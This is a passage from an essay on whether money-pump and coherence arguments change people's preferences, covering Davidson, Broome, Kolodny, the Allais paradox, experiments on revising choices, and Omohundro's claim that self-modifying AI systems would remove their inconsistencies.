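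The same goes for the trader. Suppose she found a maggot in a quince the same week she read about money pumps, and she now ranks quinces last. Both the argument and the maggot gave her a reason to change her ranking. If she changed it only because of the maggot, the argument was a reason she had but not her motivating reason, the one she actually acted on in changing her mind. Nobody could tell from her new ranking which reason she acted on, because the ranking would be the same either way.

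Davidson's opponents objected that causes fall under laws, and that no laws connect reasons with actions. He agreed that there are no such strict laws but denied that it mattered. Anyone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, though hardly anyone could state a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. If a law covers the case, it may use different terms, perhaps those of physics or neurology. His reply is convincing, but it means we could be right that an argument changed the trader's mind without being able to predict whose mind it will change next.

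Another objection was that beliefs and desires are states, while an action at a particular moment needs an event to cause it. Davidson answered that the onset of a state is an event. A driver wants to arrive safely throughout the trip, but he signals when he notices his turn. Similarly, the trader may have believed for years that it is silly to pay for nothing, and on Thursday she noticed that her three preferences formed a cycle.

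Davidson later accepted that a reason can cause an action without the person acting for that reason. In his changed version of the Oedipus story, Oedipus is hurrying along the road to kill his father when a surly old man blocks the way. Oedipus kills the man to get past, not knowing that he is his father. His desire to kill his father causes him to do so, but he does not kill his father intentionally. Likewise, if the trader is so alarmed by the money pump that she falls off her chair, hits her head and wakes up with consistent tastes, her belief in the argument caused the change, but she did not revise her preferences for a reason. Davidson thought that the reason must cause the action in the right way, perhaps through a process of reasoning, and doubted that anyone could define the right way without using further notions such as good evidence.

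### Sound arguments and convincing ones

On this account, the trader changes her preferences because she believes the argument is sound, whether or not it is. In Davidson's example, your treading on my toes explains my treading on yours only if I believe you did it, and that belief explains my action even if it is false.

An unsound argument can therefore change her preferences just as well. Suppose she prefers an apple to a pear at breakfast and a pear to an apple at dinner, and pays a dealer one cent for each swap. A friend tells her that she prefers apples to pears and pears to apples, and that the dealer is exploiting this circle to drain her of two cents a day. She is convinced, settles on pears, and from then on eats them at breakfast without enjoying them. But the friend wrongly treated an apple at breakfast and an apple at dinner as the same option. Her original preferences were coherent,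 and the swaps were worth two cents a day to her.

She might also accept a sound argument for a poor reason, such as a famous economist's recommendation. Her preferences would change in the same way, but probably less securely, since another famous economist could persuade her to change them back. If she accepted the argument because she followed its reasoning, a critic would have to find a fault in it or confuse her to reverse the change. Predicting how long the change will last, or whether it will spread to her tastes in pizza, requires knowing why she accepted the argument.

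### Which preference to drop

Philosophers usually state requirements of coherence as bans on combinations of attitudes. According to *Reasons and Rationality*, for example, rationality requires you not to believe both a claim and its negation, and not to intend two actions while believing that you cannot do both. You can obey either rule by giving up any one of the attitudes in the combination.

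This is called the wide-scope form, because "rationality requires" covers the whole combination. In the narrow-scope form, it covers only one part:

- *Narrow*: if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, then rationality requires [that you intend the means].
- *Wide*: rationality requires [that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you intend the means].

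The difference matters when the attitudes are bad. Suppose the trader intends to ruin the dealer and believes she can do so only by poisoning his fruit. On the narrow form, rationality requires her to intend to poison it, which is hard to accept. On the wide form, she can satisfy the requirement by giving up her plan to ruin him. The British philosopher John Broome did much to develop the wide-scope view.

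A wide-scope requirement against circular preferences forbids the trader from preferring apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple all at once. She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three. Suppose she starts with an apple and ten cents, and the dealer again offers her a quince, then a pear, then an apple, at a cent a swap. The results are as follows.

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first | Fruit she ends with | Cents left |
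|---|---|---|---|
| quince over apple | apple, pear, quince | apple | 10 |
| pear over quince | quince, apple, pear | quince | 9 |
| apple over pear | pear, quince, apple | pear | 8 |

Each repair puts a different fruit at the top. All three are coherent, and none would lead her to pay for a fruit she likes less. So even if we knew that she would accept the argument and change her preferences as little as possible, we could not tell which fruit she would end up wanting most.

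Removing the cycle of strict preferences isn't always enough to make her preferences transitive. She might become indifferent between the quince and the apple but still prefer the pear to the quince and the apple to the pear. This violates transitivity, which requires her to prefer the apple to the quince. She can also still lose money. If she accepts free swaps between fruits she likes equally, the dealer can swap her apple for a quince, then charge her a cent to exchange the quince for a pear and another cent to exchange the pear for an apple. If we count indifference, there are 27 possible sets of preferences between pairs of the three fruits, and only 13 are transitive.

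Something other than the requirement has to determine which preference the person gives up. Broome's account of reasoning is meant to explain how people bring their attitudes into line. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he describes reasoning as a mental process in which a person follows a rule to form a new attitude from the contents of attitudes they already have. For example, someone who believes that the shop shuts at five, and that it is now six, combines these beliefs and comes to believe that the shop is shut. They need not think about their own beliefs or about rationality, but they do need to follow the rule, which is a disposition of the kind that Carroll's Tortoise refuses to exercise.

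Broome contrasts this with higher-order reasoning, in which people think about their attitudes and what rationality requires of them. He doubts that such reasoning usually works, because it ends in a belief about which attitudes one ought to have, and that belief does not reliably produce them. This is a problem for money-pump arguments, because they are about the trader's preferences and contain no information about the fruit.

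It is less clear that the direct kind of reasoning can help her. If her preferences are judgements about what is better, she can reason that apples are better than pears and pears better than quinces, so apples are better than quinces. But she can equally well start from a different pair of judgements. Pears are better than quinces and quinces better than apples, so pears are better than apples. Or quinces are better than apples and apples better than pears, so quinces are better than pears. Each conclusion contradicts one of her original judgements, so her reasoning could go in a circle, as her trades did. If preferences aren't judgements, it is doubtful whether she can reason with them at all, a question Broome himself has raised.

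To resolve the cycle in her preferences, she needs more information about the fruit or about herself. She may find that her preference for quinces over apples was always slight, or that it came from one excellent quince. She may taste all three again. In practice, then, the money-pump argument would give her a reason to re-examine her preferences, and what she finds would determine the new ranking.

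Some philosophers object that the wide-scope form treats every way of satisfying it as equally acceptable. If the trader believes she ought to save money but doesn't intend to, she can satisfy the requirement by forming the intention or by deciding that saving is unimportant after all. The second looks like rationalisation, and nobody can sensibly reason from "I don't intend to" to "so it isn't true that I ought to". This is a real problem for requirements that link intentions to beliefs about what one ought to do, but much less of one for a requirement against cyclic preferences, since none of the three preferences in the cycle has authority over the others.

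### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

So far the trader has treated the circle as a fault. In his 2005 article "Why Be Rational?", Niko Kolodny asked whether anyone has a normative reason to be coherent as such, meaning a consideration that really counts in favour of it, and could not find one. In "Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?", he calls the belief in requirements to be coherent as such "the Myth of Formal Coherence".

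Daoust (2022), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, sets out two of Kolodny's grounds. The first is that people can satisfy every requirement of coherence and still be entirely wrong or unreasonable. A trader could have a consistent ranking of fruit that puts quinces first, even though they make her ill and she hates being ill. The second is that when people deliberate, they think about the reasons for and against an option, and rarely about whether their attitudes will satisfy a formal rule.

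Kolodny also explains why incoherence still looks like a failing. If someone's attitudes clash, they have usually responded badly to their reasons somewhere. Suppose the trader's only reason for preferring one fruit to another is how much she enjoys it. If she enjoys apples more than pears and pears more than quinces, she enjoys apples more than quinces, so her preference for quinces over apples was a mistake. Once she corrects it, her preferences are no longer circular, even though she gave no weight to coherence.

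Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have developed explanations of this sort in detail. They argue that anyone who responds correctly to their own reasons will satisfy the supposed requirements of coherence anyway. They have to show this separately for each requirement, and Daoust points out that philosophers have proposed at least 25. Kiesewetter spends two chapters on four of them. Preferences about fruit could be a hard case for this approach. If the trader's reasons permit her to prefer either fruit in every pair, then none of her three preferences is a mistake on its own, and she can respond correctly to her reasons about each pair and still have circular preferences. A defender could say that what her reasons permit for one pair depends on what she prefers in the others, but that sounds very like a requirement of coherence.

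Some philosophers have tried to answer Kolodny directly by arguing that requirements of rationality cannot be like rules of etiquette, which exist whether or not anyone has reason to follow them. Someone who thought that all talk of reasons was false could still agree that etiquette requires a thank-you letter, but would probably not agree that rationality requires anything. According to *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of Kiesewetter's book of the same name, he makes the related point that it is unclear what a rational requirement would be if nobody needed a reason to comply with it. These arguments challenge anyone who accepts rational requirements but denies that they give reasons. They do not answer Kolodny's doubt about whether the reasons exist, which Kiesewetter shares.

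*Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* accepts Kolodny's starting point, that we cannot define reasons in terms of anything more basic, and argues that people who hold this view should accept that there are reasons to be rational. According to Daoust (2020), Broome is convinced that requirements of consistency are normative but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this.

Daoust also considers the more practical answer that incoherent people are open to exploitation. He thinks this begins to answer Kolodny for some requirements, including transitivity, but not for all. For example, nobody has shown that people who fail to intend what they believe they ought to do can be money-pumped for that reason. This may not matter for the trader, since she violates transitivity. But the risk of exploitation gives her a reason to be coherent only when someone is there to take her money.

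Kolodny's challenge concerns what an incoherent agent has reason to do, so it cannot by itself show that the argument will not change her preferences. People who believe they ought to be coherent may revise their preferences even if Kolodny is right that they are mistaken, just as people have fasted to please gods who did not exist. The challenge matters more for predictions about very good reasoners. If there is no reason to be coherent as such, a careful reader might agree that every step of a money-pump argument is valid and still keep her preferences until someone actually offered her the losing trades.

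### Whether circular preferences are preferences

Davidson also held that we can make sense of attributing preferences, beliefs or intentions to someone only against a background of largely coherent attitudes. This threatens the argument in a different way from his claim about causes. He compared it with measuring weight. If three objects seemed to be heavier than one another in a circle, we would suspect the scales, because the notion of weight applies only if "heavier than" is transitive. He thought the case of preference less extreme, but he did not think we could clearly say what should convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* all at the same time.

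Davidson came to this view partly through an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. They asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options, and repeated this over several sessions. The options were complex enough that people could not remember their earlier choices, and nobody received a payoff until the end. At first some people made circular choices, but they became steadily more consistent, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. When the experimenters pooled each person's choices and treated the option picked more often in each pair as the preferred one, almost no inconsistencies remained, even from the early sessions. Davidson could not construct a formal theory to explain this and gave up experimental psychology.

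He took the experiment to show how easily we can interpret choices as consistent by treating the exceptions as slips. The participants became more coherent apparently just by choosing repeatedly, without losing money or hearing an argument. So if the fruit trader reads about money pumps and her choices become more coherent over the following weeks, we can't assume that the reading caused the change. We would need to compare her with someone who faced the same choices but didn't read about money pumps.

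On a strict version of Davidson's view, a coherence argument would have nothing to reform, because anyone whose choices went in a circle would have changed their mind, made a slip, or had no settled preference about those fruits. But if we explained every circular choice in one of these ways, no behaviour could count as evidence of a circular preference, and we would learn nothing about people from the claim that they have none. The trader would also lose the same money whether we called her dispositions circular preferences or an absence of preferences. If she wanted to keep her money, she would have the same motive to settle her tastes, though we would describe her as forming preferences rather than correcting them.

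Davidson himself asked for only "a large degree" of consistency, which leaves room for local failures such as circular preferences among three fruits in someone who otherwise knows what she wants. This weaker requirement is much more plausible, and it helps with Carroll's regress. If an agent must already be fairly coherent to have preferences at all, then any agent that a coherence argument applies to probably has some tendency to draw conclusions and adjust to them. The argument only has to get the agent to extend that tendency to a case it had overlooked.

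Alex Worsnip's account of incoherence would make this tendency universal. As Daoust explains it, Worsnip holds that attitudes are incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who holds them together tends to give up at least one once they are fully transparent. Attitudes are transparent when the person knows and consciously believes, without self-deception, that they have them, even if they don't know that the attitudes are incoherent. If Worsnip is right, the trader would find her circular preferences hard to maintain as soon as she saw them clearly, and the table of swaps would be useful mainly for showing her all three together.

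Daoust's evidence against this comes from a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about discrimination, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet according to Daoust, more than 80% of people chose it in every version of the study, including versions that made them compare the two statements directly. Some people still made the mistake after training in statistics. Daoust concludes that we have no essential disposition to form coherent attitudes.

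Worsnip could reply that the rules of probability are not part of coherence in his sense, though Daoust thinks this would be far from what philosophers have meant by the word. The study tested judgements of likelihood, not preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about the fruit trader. But it counts against the hope that she will change her preferences as soon as she sees all three together. A person can compare two incompatible judgements and feel no discomfort, because the comparison does not show why they cannot both be right.

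## What people do when shown that their choices are inconsistent

The American statistician Leonard Savage saw why two of his choices could not both be right, and changed one of them. He had built a version of expected utility theory in which probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) treats his axioms as a culmination of this subjective approach. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais confronted him with two choices that many people make in a way that breaks the axioms. Savage described his reaction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

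The choices have the same structure as the $2,400 and $2,500 version of the Allais paradox, but the prizes are much larger. The first is between these gambles:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

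Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. As with the smaller prizes, no utility function fits both preferences.

Savage then redrew the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
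| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In the last column, the outcome is the same whichever gamble he picks from a pair. Without that column, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4, so independence requires him to pick Gamble 3 over Gamble 4 if and only if he picks Gamble 1 over Gamble 2. Under this form of the rule, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, outcomes that are the same under both options should not affect the choice between them.

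Savage concluded that he only had to decide whether he preferred $500,000 outright or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and he said he had "corrected an error". Had he preferred the chance of $2,500,000, he could equally have made his choices consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

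Savage's change of mind is weak evidence about how other people would respond, because he had proposed the axioms himself and had good reason to hope that his choices were at fault. Allais thought a reasonable person could keep both original answers. In the first choice, a gambler who draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, while in the second they would probably have won nothing anyway.

### Arguments from an experimenter

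In a study published in 1968, the management researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives decisions that were likely to make them break the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers (described in Nielsen and Rehbeck, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022). *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) says this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it, but criticises its small samples, its weak or missing incentives, and the experimenter's part in guiding the revisions. The experimenter's part matters because an executive discussing his mistake with an expert on decisions may well agree out of politeness.

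In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments against the choices they had made. People who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for obeying it, people who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's answers, and everyone chose again. Few changed their minds, and violating the principle remained the most common response. However, the study had only 29 participants, and the gambles were imaginary.

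*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse that repeated this test to modern standards. In the first, 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück chose between gambles for real money. As in Savage's lottery, most of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble a person picked. The 60 people who at first broke the sure-thing principle read an argument like Savage's, and 32 of them (53%) then made consistent choices. The other 87 read an argument like Allais's, and 33 (38%) then became inconsistent. In the end, 61 people broke the principle, one more than at the start.

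These totals don't show how much the type of inconsistency changed. Before the arguments, the inconsistent choosers divided fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite, in which people gamble in the first choice and play safe in the second. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the opposite one, for which nobody had offered an argument.

The experiment had no group that chose again without reading anything, so some people might have changed their answers anyway. But second thoughts alone cannot easily explain why 31 of the 33 people who abandoned consistency switched to exactly the pattern they had just read a defence of. Careless answers would also have produced the opposite inconsistent pattern. Arguments for and against coherence both seem to change people's choices.

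### Endorsing a rule first

Before showing them any gambles, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Each rule appeared as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For transitivity, the diagram showed that someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Participants could accept this rule or make the last choice themselves. Any of their decisions could determine their payment, so accepting a bad rule could leave them with a lottery they liked less.

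There were 18 rules: six axioms, their six opposites and six meaningless rules to disguise the pattern. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C is given C rather than A, which makes their preferences circular, like the fruit trader's. Only 11% of participants accepted this rule, while 83% accepted transitivity. On average, about 85% accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted each opposite. So people didn't accept the axioms just because they were in the habit of agreeing with the experimenters or wanted to avoid choosing.

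Participants then made 33 lottery choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because they tend to produce violations of the axioms. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This fits Broome's doubt that believing you ought to have certain attitudes will reliably lead you to have them.

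Finally, participants saw each accepted rule beside the choices that broke it, with a neutral explanation of how following the rule would have led to a different choice. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each way, except for the few per cent in which people did both, or changed their choices but stayed inconsistent.

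| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Did nothing | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choosing the same way whenever the same pair comes up | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, picking A from A and B | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, picking A over C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
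| Branch independence | Keeping the same order when a part that two lotteries share is replaced | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | Keeping the same order when two lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Stochastic dominance | Picking the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six axioms | | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
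| All six opposites | | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

Across the six axioms, people who resolved a conflict usually kept the axiom and changed their choices. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, they more often dropped the rule. In a fifth of cases, though, people changed their choices to fit one of these opposite rules, which the experimenters had designed to be unattractive, presumably because they were confused or felt bound by a rule they had accepted. Similar reasons may account for part of the 47%.

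People changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 34% of cases, and to fit its opposite in 24%. When Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence online with 500 Americans, both figures were 31%. So there is little sign that independence itself persuaded anyone once they saw that they had broken it, and other reasons may account for most of the changes.

The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. This counts against the expectation that better reasoners will be the first to accept a coherence argument, though it is only a correlation and concerns an axiom that many people find hard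 to understand.

### Which axioms people will correct themselves for

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that they varied greatly between axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck had counted every violation separately, so someone who broke an axiom four times counted four times. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of their violations that each person corrected. People corrected violations of transitivity and irrelevant alternatives clearly more often than violations of the opposite rules. For the other four axioms, the difference was too small or too uncertain to support the same conclusion.

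This doesn't show that people reject those four axioms. For example, almost everybody corrected violations of consistency, but only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite axiom, so there was hardly anyone to compare them with.

In March 2025, the same researchers ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online, after publishing their analysis plan. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory experiment. They still corrected violations of the axiom more often than violations of its opposite, but left most of both uncorrected. The opposite rule had been accepted by 51% of the online participants, compared with 12% in the laboratory, so many of them had probably either misunderstood the diagrams or not looked at them closely.

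Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) got a more encouraging result in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, when they asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They split independence into six simpler rules. One is that a two-stage gamble is worth the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. When a student chose differently in two such versions of a problem, they showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. The student could then change one answer, both or neither.

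Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. The table shows how often they were inconsistent, as a percentage of the times they could have been.

| | First answers, first session | Final answers, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Circular choices | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Different answers to equivalent questions | 22.4% | 8.4% |

To check whether students were just having second thoughts, Benjamin and colleagues also showed them pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students revised 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so they were not changing answers at random. This doesn't rule out pressure from the experimenters, because a student who guessed that the experimenters wanted consistency would also have revised only the inconsistent pairs. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better control for this pressure,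 since someone who is merely eager to please should change their choices to follow those too.

Students did not come to accept every rule. One of the six, which Benjamin and colleagues call "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", is roughly that people should ignore what might have happened but didn't. Violations of this rule did not decline, even after repeated confrontations in both sessions. This would not surprise Allais's defenders, because the rule excludes considerations such as the thought of having lost a guaranteed fortune.

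### Reasons for breaking a rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too good. Next to absurd opposites, almost any sensible rule is attractive, and coloured circles give people no idea of why they might want to break it. So Herweg and colleagues left out the opposites and used gambles in which a person could have a reason to violate an axiom, such as this pair:

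| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery A also has a 42% chance of €9 and a 38% chance of nothing, while Lottery B has a 38% chance of €9 and a 42% chance of nothing. A is therefore better by stochastic dominance. But someone who picks A may get nothing and know that B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same gambles at a third of the stakes, 42% of 90 people chose B.

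Participants in the new study could revise all their answers, whether or not they had violated an axiom or accepted it in advance. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and endorsed the axiom at the end, and as intentional if the person persisted and did not endorse it. By this standard, about 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could clearly classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% violated at least one intentionally.

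"Intentional" is probably too strong a word for some of these cases, because the definition also covers someone who never understood an axiom, declined it at the start and then changed nothing. Still, the study shows that many people will stand by inconsistent choices when the gambles could lead to regret, and that people find the axioms less attractive when they aren't shown alongside silly alternatives. Initial acceptance ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the axiom.

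The layout of the gambles may also affect how people respond. Herweg and colleagues set out outcomes side by side, much as Savage did with his tickets, and cite evidence that people are more sensitive to regret when they see gambles in this form. Savage noticed from his table that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference. Another reader of the same table might notice how much they would regret turning down a certain $500,000 if they drew ticket 1.

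### Why the old and new results seem to conflict

Slovic and Tversky's study became known for showing that people do not accept Savage's axiom even after someone explains it to them, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's for showing that people regard their violations as mistakes. Much of this conflict arises because the researchers counted different things. In Humphrey and Kruse's version of Slovic and Tversky's test, 53% of those who broke the sure-thing principle corrected themselves after reading an argument for it, a higher rate than Nielsen and Rehbeck found for independence. The number of violations stayed the same only because many consistent people found the opposing argument convincing when they read it. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their consistent participants no reason to become inconsistent, so almost all the changes they could observe were towards the axioms.

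The choice of axiom also matters. The older studies became famous for their results on the Allais gambles, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck combined six axioms, some of which people find much easier to follow than others. Branch independence is the closest of the six to Allais's test, because his second pair of gambles is made by replacing a part that both gambles in the first pair share. People corrected 55% of their 22 violations of this rule and never dropped the rule itself. With so few cases, we can't tell whether people respond differently to Allais's gambles when they have endorsed the rule beforehand.

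Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that prior endorsement reduces embarrassment, since participants compare their choices with a rule they picked themselves rather than being corrected by an expert. But it may also create a commitment that people feel they should honour. It also changes who takes part in the final stage. Critics of the design have pointed out that anyone who disliked an axiom from the start never had the chance to show that they would stand by breaking it.

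People seldom correct violations of independence. Bayle and colleagues say these violations are best understood as a rejection of the axiom, but also that people may not recognise them as mistakes because mixtures of lotteries are hard to think about. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures do not clearly support the first explanation. People dropped independence in only 16% of cases. In 47%, they kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it, which looks more like confusion or tiredness than principled disagreement.

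Tiredness probably played some part. In the main experiment, people left their first violation of an axiom uncorrected 31% of the time and their last 40% of the time, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to keep a choice for themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to consider. In that version, the rate rose from 33% to 65%, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

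### A changed preference or a corrected slip

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not have made it had they known that they were breaking an axiom they accept. This includes people who misread the screen, whose corrections reveal a preference they already had, and people who understood the gambles but wanted something different after thinking about the axiom, as Savage apparently did.

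Many of the transitivity corrections could have fixed careless mistakes. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity tests, one lottery was plainly better than the others, with a higher average payment and less risk of a bad result. Circular choices in those tests were rare and probably careless. If so, the high rate of correction is not strong evidence that people with real circular preferences, such as the fruit trader who wants each swap when she makes it, would give them up.

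In other cases, people may have had no settled preference. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found hardest, and that they had changed all of them to fit it. This person seems to have used the axiom as a tie-breaker. Davidson's participants became more consistent just by choosing repeatedly, and Herweg and colleagues report that in several later studies people also moved closer to expected utility when they only revisited their choices. So some of the revisions in the other experiments would probably have happened without anyone mentioning an axiom.

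Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate error from preference statistically, using a model in which each student has a fixed attitude to risk and sometimes responds wrongly. They estimated that the variance of these errors fell by 70% between the first answers and the end of the second session, and found no systematic change in how much risk students were willing to take. We would expect this if the procedure had corrected errors without changing students' attitudes to risk. But the model is built on the assumption that every student's true preferences satisfy expected utility theory, so any departure from the theory counts as an error. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether some students had incoherent preferences and gave them up.

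Mongin (2019) recommends collecting people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and giving special weight to the choices of those whose judgements show them to be rational. He revives the idea from experiments that some of Allais's followers carried out in the 1970s. Asking for reasons is sensible, because a person might say they misread the second gamble, which we couldn't learn from their revised answer alone. But choosing the rational group is difficult, because if researchers select people who already accept independence, they will find that rational people accept it.

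There is little evidence on whether revised preferences last. Benjamin and colleagues report low rates of inconsistency for the second session, but these come from the end of it, after the experimenters had confronted the students with their inconsistencies again. These rates therefore do not show how much of the first session's improvement survived the weeks in between. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not follow up after their participants corrected particular choices.

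A good test would be to give people new gambles a month later, with different prizes and no reminder of the axiom. Someone who had learned to ignore the shared tickets should do so again, while someone who had only made two answers consistent would probably return to Allais's pattern. In the closest existing evidence, people who had accepted an axiom in the abstract, often only minutes earlier, broke it as often as everyone else. They needed to see the rule next to their own choices, which no one will arrange for them outside a laboratory.

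These people also did not see a full coherence argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them a rule and the choices that broke it, but did not suggest that they could lose anything by breaking it. Savage's reasoning about the tickets does not mention losses either. So these experiments measure how attractive people find the axioms and how far they will adjust their choices to fit them. Someone unmoved by the sure-thing principle might still be persuaded by a demonstration that a dealer could take their money.

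## Whether losses give an agent reason to become coherent

Losing money to a dealer gives someone a more ordinary reason to change than just reading an axiom does. Kolodny doubts that anyone has reason to be coherent as such, but he could agree that almost everyone has reason to keep their money. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro based a prediction about AI on this sort of reason in 2007 and 2008. He called inconsistencies that cause a system to lose resources without benefit "vulnerabilities". He argued that a system able to modify itself would remove its vulnerabilities, and that a system with none left would act as an expected utility maximiser.

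The last step doesn't follow. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley has pointed out, Omohundro's derivation ignores completeness and continuity, so a system could remove every vulnerability Omohundro considered and still violate two of the four axioms. The earlier step, that a system with a vulnerability will remove it, is a prediction about behaviour, and no theorem could establish it by itself.

### From a vulnerability to a repair

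Whether an agent repairs its incoherence depends on four conditions that AI Impacts lists: the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. Omohundro assumes the last condition, which is reasonable for software that can rewrite itself but much less so for people.

An agent that has a list of its preferences can easily detect a circle in them. If it strictly prefers one option in every pair, it only has to count how many others each option beats. There is a circle exactly when two options have the same count, as in the fruit trader's case, where each fruit beats one other. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs to check, which a computer could do almost instantly. Getting the list is the difficult part, since an agent may have no better access to its inner preferences than an observer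 does.

The size of the loss depends on the dealer. Suppose the fruit trader has plenty of money, and that sorting out her tastes would take effort worth $5 to her. If the dealer takes six cents a day, sorting them out would save her that much in 84 days. If he comes once a year and takes three cents, it would take 167 years. In the second case, an intelligent agent that fully understood its own incoherence would not fix it.

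The trader also has a reason not to repair her preferences. If she reverses her preference for quinces over apples, she will take the apple when someone later offers her both, which is the wrong choice by her present tastes. Thornley notes that agents often have this kind of reason to keep their current preferences. A self-modifying system would have to weigh that reason against the money it expects to save. Omohundro's claim is therefore most plausible where dealers are common and the preferences at stake are weak.

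### An apple worth one dollar and two dollars

All of this assumes that the agent regards the loss as bad, which it may not. Grace gives the example of an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If indifference is transitive, the agent is indifferent between $1 and $2.

The problem gets worse if the trades continue. Starting with one apple, the agent can sell it for $2, buy two apples at $1 each, sell those for $4, and so on, until it has 1,024 apples after ten rounds. It would be just as willing to start with 1,024 apples, sell them at $1 each, buy 512 at $2 each, and continue until it had one. Since it is indifferent to every step in both directions, it seems to be indifferent between one apple and 1,024.

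The incoherence spreads to other goods too. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, it is worth one apple and also two apples. Grace compares this with logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. She wasn't sure that incoherence always spreads so far. One reader suggested that an agent could contain it by refusing to trade some kinds of goods for others, as people do with things they consider sacred.

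An agent in this position can't easily complain about losing its dollar to the dealer, because the loss was equivalent to a series of trades the agent found acceptable. It could conclude that the loss was acceptable as well. Grace also asked why the agent should become more coherent. By its own valuations, becoming less coherent would seem just as good.

The puzzle depends on the agent's indifference being transitive, which we can't assume of incoherent agents and which isn't true of this one. Without transitivity, we can't conclude that it is indifferent between $1 and $2. If we asked it directly, it would presumably choose $2, so it isn't indifferent to everything. But it still has three attitudes that conflict: an apple is worth $1, an apple is worth $2, and $2 is better than $1. Grace asks why the last of these should take priority over the other two.

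### Comparing now with three steps ago

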